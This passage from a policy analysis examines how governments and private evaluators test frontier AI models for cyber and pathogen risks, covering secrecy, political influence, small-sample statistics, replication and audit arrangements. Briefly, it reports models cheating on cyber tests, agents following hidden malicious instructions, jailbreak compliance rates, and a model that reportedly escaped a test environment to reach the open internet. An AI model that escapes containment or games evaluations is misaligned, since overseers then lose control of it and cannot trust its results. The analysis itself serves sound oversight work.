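Britain has a milder version of this conflict. The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, which also breaks into foreign networks. But UK AISI is in a different department and publishes many of its findings, so other experts can disagree with the NCSC's advice.

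### Political influence

Giving CAISSI the final judgement would avoid the NSA's conflict, because CAISSI does no spying. But two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that the administration could change or play down CAISSI's findings to suit the technology industry.

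That fear is harder to dismiss now that the centre has stopped publishing its assessments of models. Hickok cites reports that the administration asked it to stop in June. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. None of this proves that anyone has altered a finding.

Political pressure could change a finding without changing a test score. In the water-company example, an official who assumed 10 attempts a year instead of 100 would cut the estimate of expected harm by 90%. If the government published only its conclusion that the risk was low, readers couldn't see which assumption had produced it.

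Others reply that closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money, which is plausible for such a small centre. Agencies that hold secret information may respond faster to a request that has White House support, and a warning that goes straight to the president may lead to action when a technical report would not. But Congress sets the centre's budget, and a new president may have less interest in it. Closeness would also do little to convince foreign governments or rival developers that the centre's findings are impartial.

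Developers have reason to care about impartiality. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic has been in a dispute with the administration. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of the government granting the Republican National Committee early access to a model but refusing it to the Democrats.

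Courts have partly restrained the government in that dispute. According to Harris and Cho, one court permanently blocked a key action against Anthropic on constitutional and procedural grounds, while an appeals court upheld another. A court would probably find it harder to review a decision based on a classified threshold. The Center for American Progress accepts that the export controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, but without published reasons, outsiders would struggle to tell whether such a decision was motivated by security or by a grudge.

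The Super Intelligence Force brings several competing interests into one group. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence. Emil Michael, one of his deputies on the Force, is a senior official at the Defense Department, which buys frontier models. Andrew Ferguson, another deputy, chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is also investigating AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump wants the Force both to keep America ahead in AI and to report on the risks.

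The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar combination of duties, promoting nuclear power while regulating its safety. Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened regulation, and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Super Intelligence Force has no comparable basis in law, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised it for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

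The Force has already taken part in one public judgement about what AI can do. At a meeting on 3 December, its members and the companies that had signed the accord discussed AI companies' recent discoveries relevant to cryptography, which protects bank payments and private messages. Reuters reported that both groups "reiterated the government's assessment" that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That assessment may well be right, but AI companies helped present this reassuring view of their own industry's discoveries, and a cryptographer could not check it without knowing how the government reached it.

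## Checking results that cannot be published

Scientists normally test a surprising result by having a second team repeat the experiment. To repeat a secret test of whether a model could help attack a power grid, that team may need access to an unreleased model, private questions and sometimes security clearances. If it can't get them, everyone else has to trust the first team, which may never discover its own mistakes.

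### How much ten runs can show

A tester chooses the prompts, the software tools the model may use, the computing budget and the number of runs, and each choice can change the result. GPT-6 Astra got through UK AISI's Zero Energy network in all 11 runs, taking a median of 42.6 hours. If the institute had stopped every run after 40 hours, it would have recorded at most 5 successes.

Choices like that usually make a model look safer than it is. A failure looks the same in the record whether the model lacked a tool or lacked the ability. Even with a good set-up, failures prove less than successes. A model that succeeds in one run in ten has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and an attacker can keep trying after that. A tester would need 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that model succeed at least once.

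Claude Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, show how much chance can affect a score based on ten attempts. The first version finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as UK AISI reported, and a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, finished it in 1 of 10.

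| Model | Completed attacks | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothetical model that always fails | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The interval covers the true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a result of 3 in 10, a model whose true rate was at the lower end would do that well or better only 2.5 per cent of the time, and one whose true rate was at the upper end would do that badly or worse just as rarely.

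The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a great deal. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small sets of results, gives the probability, p, that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. The two versions had 9 successes in 20 runs between them. Those successes could be spread over the runs in 167,960 ways, and in 62,120 of them one version gets three or fewer and the other six or more, so p is about 0.37. Scientists usually want p below 0.05. Even the gap between Kimi K3's 1 in 10 and the newer Mythos Preview's 6 in 10 narrowly misses that standard (p ≈ 0.06).

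The newer version may well be better, but ten runs of each are too few to show it. If a second team did ten more runs of each version and got the same proportions, the totals would be 6 in 20 and 12 in 20, and p would fall to about 0.11. A third round with the same proportions would bring it to about 0.04. Extra runs take little effort once a range exists, so the harder part for an outside team is getting access to the model and the range.

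More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they can't correct a flaw in the test. A second team using a copy of Zero Energy would have had the same misconfigured router, so a hundred more successes would only have measured more precisely how well the model attacks a network with that mistake. A team that built its own network from the same written plan might have configured the router correctly. If the model had then scored lower, both teams would have had a reason to look for the cause.

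Two teams can also get different scores because one wrote worse prompts or missed some of the model's cheating. To find out why their scores differ, they have to compare detailed records of the runs, which is difficult if one team isn't allowed to show its records to the other.

### How the American reports stopped

Until June 2026, outsiders could read some of the American government's results. In November 2025 the centre now called CAISSI, then CAISI, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Chinese model, on cyber, software, science and mathematics tasks. It published its finding that the model was the most capable Chinese one at the time but still behind the leading American ones. It also published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

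On 9 June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. The story, which Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the halt would apply while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together, but her published statement neither confirmed nor explained the instruction.

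The same sources said White House officials had also told the centre to take down its May announcement of testing agreements. The sources described the halt as part of a struggle inside the administration, where some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre already did. OpenAI sided with the centre, which may reflect respect for its testers, but a developer also has reason to prefer a civilian office with no power over it to a security agency that might delay a release.

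Congress began asking about the halt in June, earlier than most coverage suggests. In a letter dated 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help later researchers. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the agency and the centre to work together.

In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask for the specific justification for blocking the reports (Khanna, 2026). He was particularly concerned about Chinese propaganda. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, the centre was to study how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions and publish the results as appropriate. Khanna said the centre's latest evaluations had left that subject out.

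The administration has refused or not formally answered other requests for information. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in October that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint concerns the whole department, and the announcement does not mention CAISSI. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House cyber office declined to give the non-profit Protect Democracy key documents about the voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement in September.

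CAISSI has continued to publish some work, though. In July NIST published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 by the centre and UK AISI. DualChem and guidance on AI incidents followed in October, and the draft guide to uplift studies came out in November. The Associated Press reported, in a story on ABC News, that the centre has stopped publishing its research. That is too broad for methods and guidance, but it seems right for the reports that matter most here, since there is no public sign of a new CAISSI assessment of an American model.

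Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two sources who say the centre has continued to test such models in private. It appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government forced the company to suspend that model in June, but the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Without a published report, outsiders cannot judge whether the results should have had more influence.

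### What readers could check in the DeepSeek evaluation

The centre's first DeepSeek evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tasks. It found the DeepSeek models weaker on most of them, with some of the largest gaps in software and cyber tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Software agents based on that model were also 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing.

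Because the report was public, readers could question these comparisons. Some of the American models were available only through their developers' own services, which may add filters that a downloaded model lacks, so part of the gap between 94 and 8 per cent could come from the filters. The comparison would still be useful to a company choosing between the products, but it would be weaker evidence about the models themselves.

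A twelvefold difference is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. A rise from 1 to 12 per cent and a rise from 8 to 96 per cent are both twelvefold, but they would call for very different precautions. An official who hears only the ratio in a briefing can't look up the underlying rates, as a reader of the full report could.

Readers could also compare the evidence with the way the government presented it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Scores on 19 sets of tasks can support the claim that these DeepSeek models were weaker and easier to misuse, but not a general warning about foreign AI. Readers could fairly ask why a centre with early access to American models was publishing its harshest findings about a competitor's models.

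Finally, anyone with enough computing power could download the DeepSeek models and repeat the tests that used public questions. The centre's most checkable reports were therefore about models that outsiders could already examine themselves. Readers can do none of this with an unreleased American model unless the government or the developer helps, so any check has to work with less than full disclosure.

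### A second team with clearances

The most direct solution is to give the same secrets to another qualified team, which can repeat the runs, reread the model's answers and question the threat model. American nuclear weapons laboratories already work this way. Since the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design warheads, have reviewed each other's judgements about whether ageing weapons still work. Their different histories and some rivalry give each a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

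The published parts of Executive Order 14409 do not require such a second team for the cyber threshold. Liu's proposal to bring in assessors from federally funded research centres would provide one, but the government would still choose its members and control their clearances.

A cleared team can also be right and be overruled. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies thought Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. Their objection went into a classified intelligence estimate that adopted the majority view. Inspections after the invasion supported the experts. Because the estimate was secret, outside engineers who might have agreed with them couldn't weigh the arguments before the war.

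### Joint tests by two governments

A joint finding by two governments is harder to overrule, because a White House that wanted to soften it would also have to persuade the British government. The American and British institutes have tested models together since late 2024, when they examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and NIST announced the results.

Their assessment of Kimi K3 came out within days of the model's release on 16 July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, on one set of 41 tasks, leading American models produced complete working attacks in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, unlike most differences between models given ten attempts each at The Last Ones. The assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks.

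A joint report by two governments is still only one result. The Last Ones belongs to UK AISI and has no active defenders, a limitation that American participation did not correct. The two countries are also close allies with a similar interest in how Chinese models compare. In practice, a joint test of an American model also needs the US government's consent, as British officials learned in September 2026.

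Separate tests of the same model are a better check. The American centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, and UK AISI separately tested the model on its own short exercises and simulated networks and published the results. If two institutes with different tests rank a model similarly, the ranking is less likely to be due to a flaw in either test. UK AISI also planned to put Kimi K3 through the same exercises once its developer, Moonshot AI, released the model for download.

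Private testers could also examine Kimi K3 after that release. Khanna cites a researcher's report that the model escaped a test environment in August and reached the open internet. This was a different kind of problem from those in the preliminary government assessment, which had focused on what the model could do when told to attack. It became known because someone outside government could run the model.

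More governments can join when the material is harmless. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched in 2024 with partners including Britain, Japan and Singapore, began with a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1. Several institutes ran similar tests on general knowledge, languages and invented facts, and found that small differences in method could affect the scores, an effect that replication should reveal. But none of those subjects required secrecy, and the members would probably be much less willing to share a hard test on pathogens.

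### Published methods and secret questions

A tester can publish how it built a test while keeping the questions secret, as Scale AI and CAISSI did with DualChem. Readers know that DualChem has 600 questions, which fields of chemistry they come from and who reviewed them. The NIST programme that Kelley describes also keeps its test data secret.

Keeping the questions secret guards against memorised answers, and publishing the method lets chemists object if the test covers the wrong topics, much as NIST's consultation does for uplift studies. But the questions can still be bad even if the method is well described. If 30 of DualChem's 600 answer keys were wrong, a chemist who answered every question correctly would score 95 per cent, and no outsider would know why.

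An independent reviewer could check a random sample of the questions. If the reviewer drew 60 of the 600 and found nothing wrong with them, the reviewer could be roughly 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the whole set were faulty. The tester would have shown a tenth of its questions to one more person. The reviewer would need to be as skilled as the people who wrote the questions, or would approve faulty ones.

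The tester can also publish a digital fingerprint of the question set before the first run. It reveals nothing useful about the questions, but changing even one word of them would produce a different fingerprint. An inspector who later sees the questions can use it to confirm that nobody replaced them after an inconvenient result. This would partly address the fear that officials might alter findings, though it couldn't stop them from misreporting the score.

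### Harmless stand-ins

Evaluators can also replace the dangerous task with a safe one that needs similar skills. The Active Site trial, for example, had beginners work with a harmless virus. Any university with a suitable laboratory could repeat the trial and publish everything, including the participants' mistakes. Repeating it would be worthwhile because its main result was based on nine successes.

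In 2024 a large group led by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The group removed material it considered too dangerous and published the rest, so anyone can repeat a test and check the answers. Developers can also train on the questions, which gradually makes high scores less informative.

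The larger problem is that a stand-in may leave out a step that is critical to the real threat. A model could be very good at helping someone grow a harmless virus but useless at a stage that only a dangerous virus requires, or the reverse. A cleared team could check for this by giving both the real test and the stand-in to, say, ten older models. If the two tests ranked the models in nearly the same order, the team could publish that fact without revealing the real questions, and outsiders could rely on the stand-in with more confidence. They would still have to trust the cleared team's comparison, and the rankings might no longer match once a new model with very different strengths was included.

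Cyber evaluators already use stand-ins for almost everything, because they test on simulated networks. Making a simulation more realistic can bring back the secrecy problem. A simulation that copied a real waterworks, including its unfixed flaws, would be a better test, but it would also show how to attack that waterworks.

### Sealed computing environments

CAISSI and OpenMined are working on evaluations that keep data confidential. One way to do that is to use a sealed computing environment, which is a specially protected part of a computer. The developer sends it an encrypted model, the tester sends it encrypted questions, and both approve the program that will run there. The computer decrypts the material only inside the protected part, runs the test and releases the score with a digital signature showing which program it used.

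A signed score can show which version of a model got a particular result on a particular set of questions. That would have helped to distinguish the two versions of Mythos Preview. It would also make replication easier, since a third party could rerun the same sealed package without negotiating access to the model or the questions.

OpenMined had already tried the idea with Anthropic and UK AISI, using an old public model and public biology questions instead of real secrets. That was a sensible test of whether the software worked, but nobody had much reason to attack it. A model worth billions of dollars would attract far more determined thieves. In October 2025, university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD versions of this technology.

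The signature also doesn't show whether the questions are good. If the answer key is wrong, everyone who reruns the package will get the same wrong score. Somebody also has to check that the model in the sealed environment is the one the developer later sells, with the same tools and computing budget. Long cyber tests are even harder to check, because a tester who sees only a score can't read the records to find out whether the model cheated.

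### Public summaries of secret results

Governments can also publish a result in layers, with a summary for the public, a fuller report for people who need it and a classified annex. When five Democratic senators wrote to the White House about its restrictions on new models in August 2026, they asked for "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary" (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*).

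For an evaluation, the public layer could give the model's version, the number of runs and successes, the computing budget and whether the safeguards were on. Readers could then work out an interval like those for The Last Ones. The public layer could also report whether a second team had repeated the test and whether that team agreed. None of these details would teach an attacker how to carry out an attack.

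There is a reasonable case for delaying even these figures, since a thief could use them to work out which unreleased model is most worth stealing. But the case weakens once a model is on sale and its abilities are widely known. UK AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after its release, in enough detail for outsiders to learn about the router, the missing updates and the absence of defenders.

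The main danger of a public summary is that its author decides what to leave out. In 2002 the American government published an unclassified version of its assessment of Iraq's weapons, which noted only that some specialists disagreed with the majority about the aluminium tubes. Readers could not tell that the dissenters included the government's own centrifuge experts. A summary of an AI evaluation could mislead in the same way if it mentioned a disagreement but not who disagreed or why. Letting the second team write its own paragraph, subject only to a check for classified material, would make such omissions harder.

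A government tester that publishes little can still get some findings to the public through developers' documents. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from CAISI. But the developer writes these documents, so readers can't tell whether it left out a more serious finding unless the tester is free to publish its own account.

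## Ways to divide the work between public and private evaluators

A second team can check a secret test only if it is given access, which depends on how governments, developers and outside evaluators divide the work of designing, running and judging tests. Five arrangements are in use or under serious discussion.

| Arrangement | Who designs | Who runs | Who judges | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
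| Government institute alone | Institute, with some contractors | Institute | Institute | Taxpayers |
| Outside experts test, government judges | Both | Outside experts | Government | Government, or each side its own costs |
| Research centres assess, agencies decide | Agencies | Publicly funded research centres | Cleared agencies | Taxpayers |
| Developer hires an evaluator under public oversight | Developer and evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator, then developer | Developer |
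| Evaluators embedded in the laboratory | Evaluator, within an agreed scope | Evaluator | Evaluator, then developer | Developer, or the evaluator's donors |

### A government institute on its own

UK AISI comes closest to doing everything itself. It builds cyber ranges with some outside help, runs them, and publishes its interpretation of the results. It can keep hazardous material inside one organisation and take advice from the NCSC's intelligence staff. But a test's reviewers may work beside its builders and share their blind spots. UK AISI's own review missed the misconfigured router in Zero Energy.

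Capacity is another weak point, especially when testing has a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI would have to test models before release but could not block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a shortage of testers could lead to models being released before testing was finished.

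The Institute for Security and Technology still sees a case for government testing, because there are only about five leading developers. A public team could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. But the workload depends more on the number of models than on the number of developers. If five developers each released a model every two months, the team would have to test 30 a year. At 35 person-months per model, the lowest of Stein and colleagues' estimates, that would take about 88 full-time staff.

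### Outside experts test and government judges

Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (May 2026) proposed a division of labour much like the one behind DualChem. Agencies would choose the risks they need to know about and contribute subject expertise. Private evaluators would build the tests, run them and report to the agencies, which would interpret the findings and warn infrastructure operators. Developers would provide early access under formal agreements. Scale argues that this could start immediately, without new laws or agencies.

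Scale calls private evaluators the "backbone" of the scheme and would be an obvious candidate for the work. It also works for leading AI developers, so it could be testing its own customers' models. Its description of the problem also supports its case for private evaluators. Scale wrote that the US government had no standing, independent capability to evaluate models and could not assess a new Chinese model within days. By then CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and in July CAISI and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3 within days of its release.

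Dividing the work still has advantages. Agencies can draw on biologists outside government without sharing intelligence with them, and can hire more evaluators when several models need testing at once.

DualChem shows that the arrangement works for unclassified chemistry, but it doesn't show who would pay to expand it. FedScoop describes the partnership as a cooperative research agreement. Under American law, an agency can contribute staff and facilities to such an agreement but not money, so Scale presumably covered its own costs. A company may do that for a benchmark that advertises its skills, but it is unlikely to test every important model for free.

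Contracting out the tests fails if the government can't tell good work from bad. An agency that receives only a score won't know whether the model cheated or the contractor stopped the runs too early. It needs the full records and staff who can interpret them, which they probably learned to do by running tests themselves. An agency that outsourced all its testing could slowly become as dependent on contractors as the FAA was on Boeing. The contractor's staff also need clearances whenever the test questions reveal classified information.

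### Research centres assess and agencies decide

Mingyan Liu's full plan would leave the final decision with the NSA's director but have federally funded research and development centres do the testing (Federation of American Scientists, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026). These centres are non-profit or university-run organisations that work almost entirely for the government. She names four with experience of classified cyber work, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

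The NSA, CISA and the Treasury would write the classified benchmark, as they do under Executive Order 14409. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to a centre, and the developer would give that centre access directly. The centre would test the model on isolated computers and keep complete logs. For each standard, it would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would then decide. The "undetermined" option is a good idea because a model that fails all ten of its test attempts may still succeed fairly often over many more.

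Liu takes this pattern from FedRAMP, the American programme that authorises cloud-computing services for federal use. Independent assessors test a service against federal standards, and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk. The comparison is imperfect because cloud companies choose and pay their assessors, whereas Liu would have the Defense Department do both. The cloud standards are also public, so a company can dispute an assessor's reading of them, which nobody outside the process could do with a classified benchmark.

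Liu suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. She estimates the work would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually, including 20 to 30 to run 15 to 30 evaluations. That is roughly one staff-year per evaluation, well under half of Stein and colleagues' lowest estimate for a new model. Liu's figure is lower partly because her plan covers only cyber capability. She calls her staffing figures very general and hypothetical.

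One objection is that CAISSI could do this work if it had the money. Even Liu's lower annual figure would triple the centre's funding. Liu replies that CAISSI doesn't have the money yet and that the executive order keeps authority among national-security agencies, which do not include NIST. The second point describes the order fairly but doesn't show that the order divides the work well.

The research centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the centre, pay it and receive its report. Liu accepts that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still be better than having one agency check models against its own standard. That seems right for mistakes in running the test, but mistakes in the benchmark itself would probably remain, because the centre's job would be to apply it.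 The Defense Department could reduce this problem by also asking the centre to critique the benchmark in writing.

A variant would put a new research centre under the Commerce Department. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that such a centre could recruit from the same pool as industry while staying independent of commercial interests. The centre would avoid the NSA's conflict of interest but would have to build up the secure facilities that existing centres already have. For pathogens, the government could use its national laboratories. Los Alamos is a federally funded centre of the same legal type and has already run a small biology trial with its own employees.

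Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. They must have technical expertise in AI and be independent of every company that provides AI models. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. American evaluators have no comparable right. The Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information, but it does not give the Commission's experts access to any country's classified material. National security remains the responsibility of the EU's member states, so the experts might get full access to a model and still lack intelligence about who wants to misuse it.

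### Evaluators that developers hire

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). From 2028, developers must hire an independent auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but even the larger fine is small compared with what a frontier model earns.

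The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars either from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the findings. An auditor that wants to be hired again still has some reason to be lenient.

The audit is also narrow. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains that auditors will confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. If a developer's safety framework calls for a virology test, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran it, but the law does not ask the auditor to run a better one.

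The law defines catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with biological weapons, if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It includes cyber attacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a power grid might therefore fall outside the definition if a skilled hacker directed the model step by step.

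The Senate's text has rules for sensitive material but doesn't mention security clearances. A developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The developer may redact the published report to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, and the copies it gives state officials may have redactions too. A state cannot grant federal clearances, and federal secrecy law would override an auditor's right under state law to see a classified test result.

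California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate evaluators without requiring developers to hire any. SB 813 gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows the companies they assess to pay them at market rates, regardless of the result. These organizations can redact documents for national security or public safety, but must normally explain what kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years.

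AB 1405 will require auditors to register with the state from 2029. Under its rules, given in full in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and they must report anything they could not examine. They also may not audit their own work, so a firm that had built a developer's cyber test could not audit that test. This rule would be useful because Irregular supplies tests to several developers and to UK AISI. But the law applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it probably would not cover a test that only measures capability. Neither California law sets up a way to handle classified information.

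Conflict-of-interest rules give evaluators little bargaining power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger measures in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He proposed mandatory tests by qualified third parties, including for biological weapons and cybersecurity, and a government agency that could block a dangerous model.

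Such an agency could also choose the evaluator. In the Indian field experiment that Stein and colleagues cite, some pollution auditors were randomly assigned to factories and paid from a central fund. They were far less likely than other auditors to report falsely that a factory met the legal limits. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the evaluators. The industry would still cover the cost, but companies couldn't pick a lenient tester.

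### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Amodei pledged on 12 September 2026 to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator can follow a model from training to release instead of seeing only what the developer submits. This would make it harder for a company to play down an important new feature, as Boeing did with MCAS.

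Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work in its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have roughly the same access as the company's own risk teams, except for a few categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR decides what to publish. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

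Those terms are better than the ones under discussion ten days earlier. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, but said it reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it has not worked with before. That rule gives the least freedom to new evaluators, who may be the most likely to notice something the regular evaluators have come to accept.

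Payment can also threaten an evaluator's independence. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. It also cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Non-profits in Anthropic's pilots would use their own funding, which protects their independence as long as their donors keep giving.

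OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. For example, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

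Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people in October for violating its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on conversations with staff will learn less if they fear for their jobs.

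OpenAI's first embedded assessments concern alignment and safeguards, and do not focus on pathogens or power grids. Anthropic's scheme includes SecureBio at one of its levels of access, so it may cover more biology. Neither company has announced that its embedded evaluators will handle classified information.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that banks get much larger teams and that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Bank examiners also work for a public body, and the bank has no legal power to remove them, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to have them. A government could embed its own examiners if it passed a law giving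 them access.

### One model, 30 days, both risks

Suppose an American developer offers the government an unreleased model for 30 days and supplies a version without safeguards. The developer's own tests suggest the model is unusually good at both biology and hacking. Executive Order 14409 provides only for the cyber review, so the biology tests would take place under the developer's voluntary agreement with CAISSI.

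Nobody could build serious tests in that time. UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and the Active Site laboratory trial ran for eight weeks. The evaluators would have to build the tests, sign the contracts and get any clearances before the model arrived. A reasonable allocation for an institute as small as CAISSI would be:

| Step | Pathogen test | Infrastructure cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | CAISSI, with advice from intelligence agencies | NSA and CISA, with power and water companies |
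| Writing the test | Private biologists, with a cleared official reading the questions | A security firm and equipment makers build a range, and the NSA writes a separate classified test |
| Running it | Private biologists on secure computers | A second security firm runs the range, and a cleared research centre runs the classified test |
| Judging the result | CAISSI, with virologists who did not write the test | CAISSI for the range, the NSA's director for the classified threshold |
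| Checking | Another biologist re-marks a sample of answers | CAISSI reads the run records, and UK AISI tests the model on its own range |

For the pathogen test, intelligence agencies would describe the likely attackers, and the biologists could work from that description without seeing any intelligence reports. The biologists would also run the test, because expert red-teaming depends on someone thinking of the next question. CAISI would judge the result because it has no product to release, and it could ask the intelligence agencies how many people might attempt such a project.

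For the cyber test, plant operators would help with the threat model because they know which failures would cause a blackout. CAISI would own the cyber range so that every developer's models were tested on the same one. A firm that hadn't built the range would run it, and might notice faults in it. Any test that relied on flaws the NSA keeps secret would go to a research centre whose staff have security clearances. UK AISI's check would need the White House's consent.

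A larger institute might prefer to do all the unclassified work itself. The next table compares that with using outside teams. Its figures for days and risk of faults are illustrative assumptions.

| | One institute does everything | Outside teams test, CAISSI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Giving testers access | 2 days | 4 days |
| Testing | 20 days | 15 days |
| Reviewing and judging | 8 days | 11 days |
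| Organisations holding hazardous material | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that a serious fault goes unnoticed | 10% | 5% to 8% |

The outside teams lose five days of testing, but this can have only a small effect on their chance of seeing the model succeed. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours per run on Zero Energy, an evaluator with three copies of the range could complete 33 runs in the institute's 20 days or 24 in an outside team's 15. If the model's true success rate were one in ten, the institute would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, and the outside team would have a 92 per cent chance. But if the government started negotiating the contract only when the model arrived, and this took ten more days, the outside team would have time for just six runs and its chance would fall to 47 per cent.

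The single institute does better on secrecy. With outside teams, the biologists and the security firm would hold hazardous material as well as CAISSI. If each organisation had a 1 per cent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would rise from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. The classified cyber test would be equally secret either way, since only people with clearances could run it.

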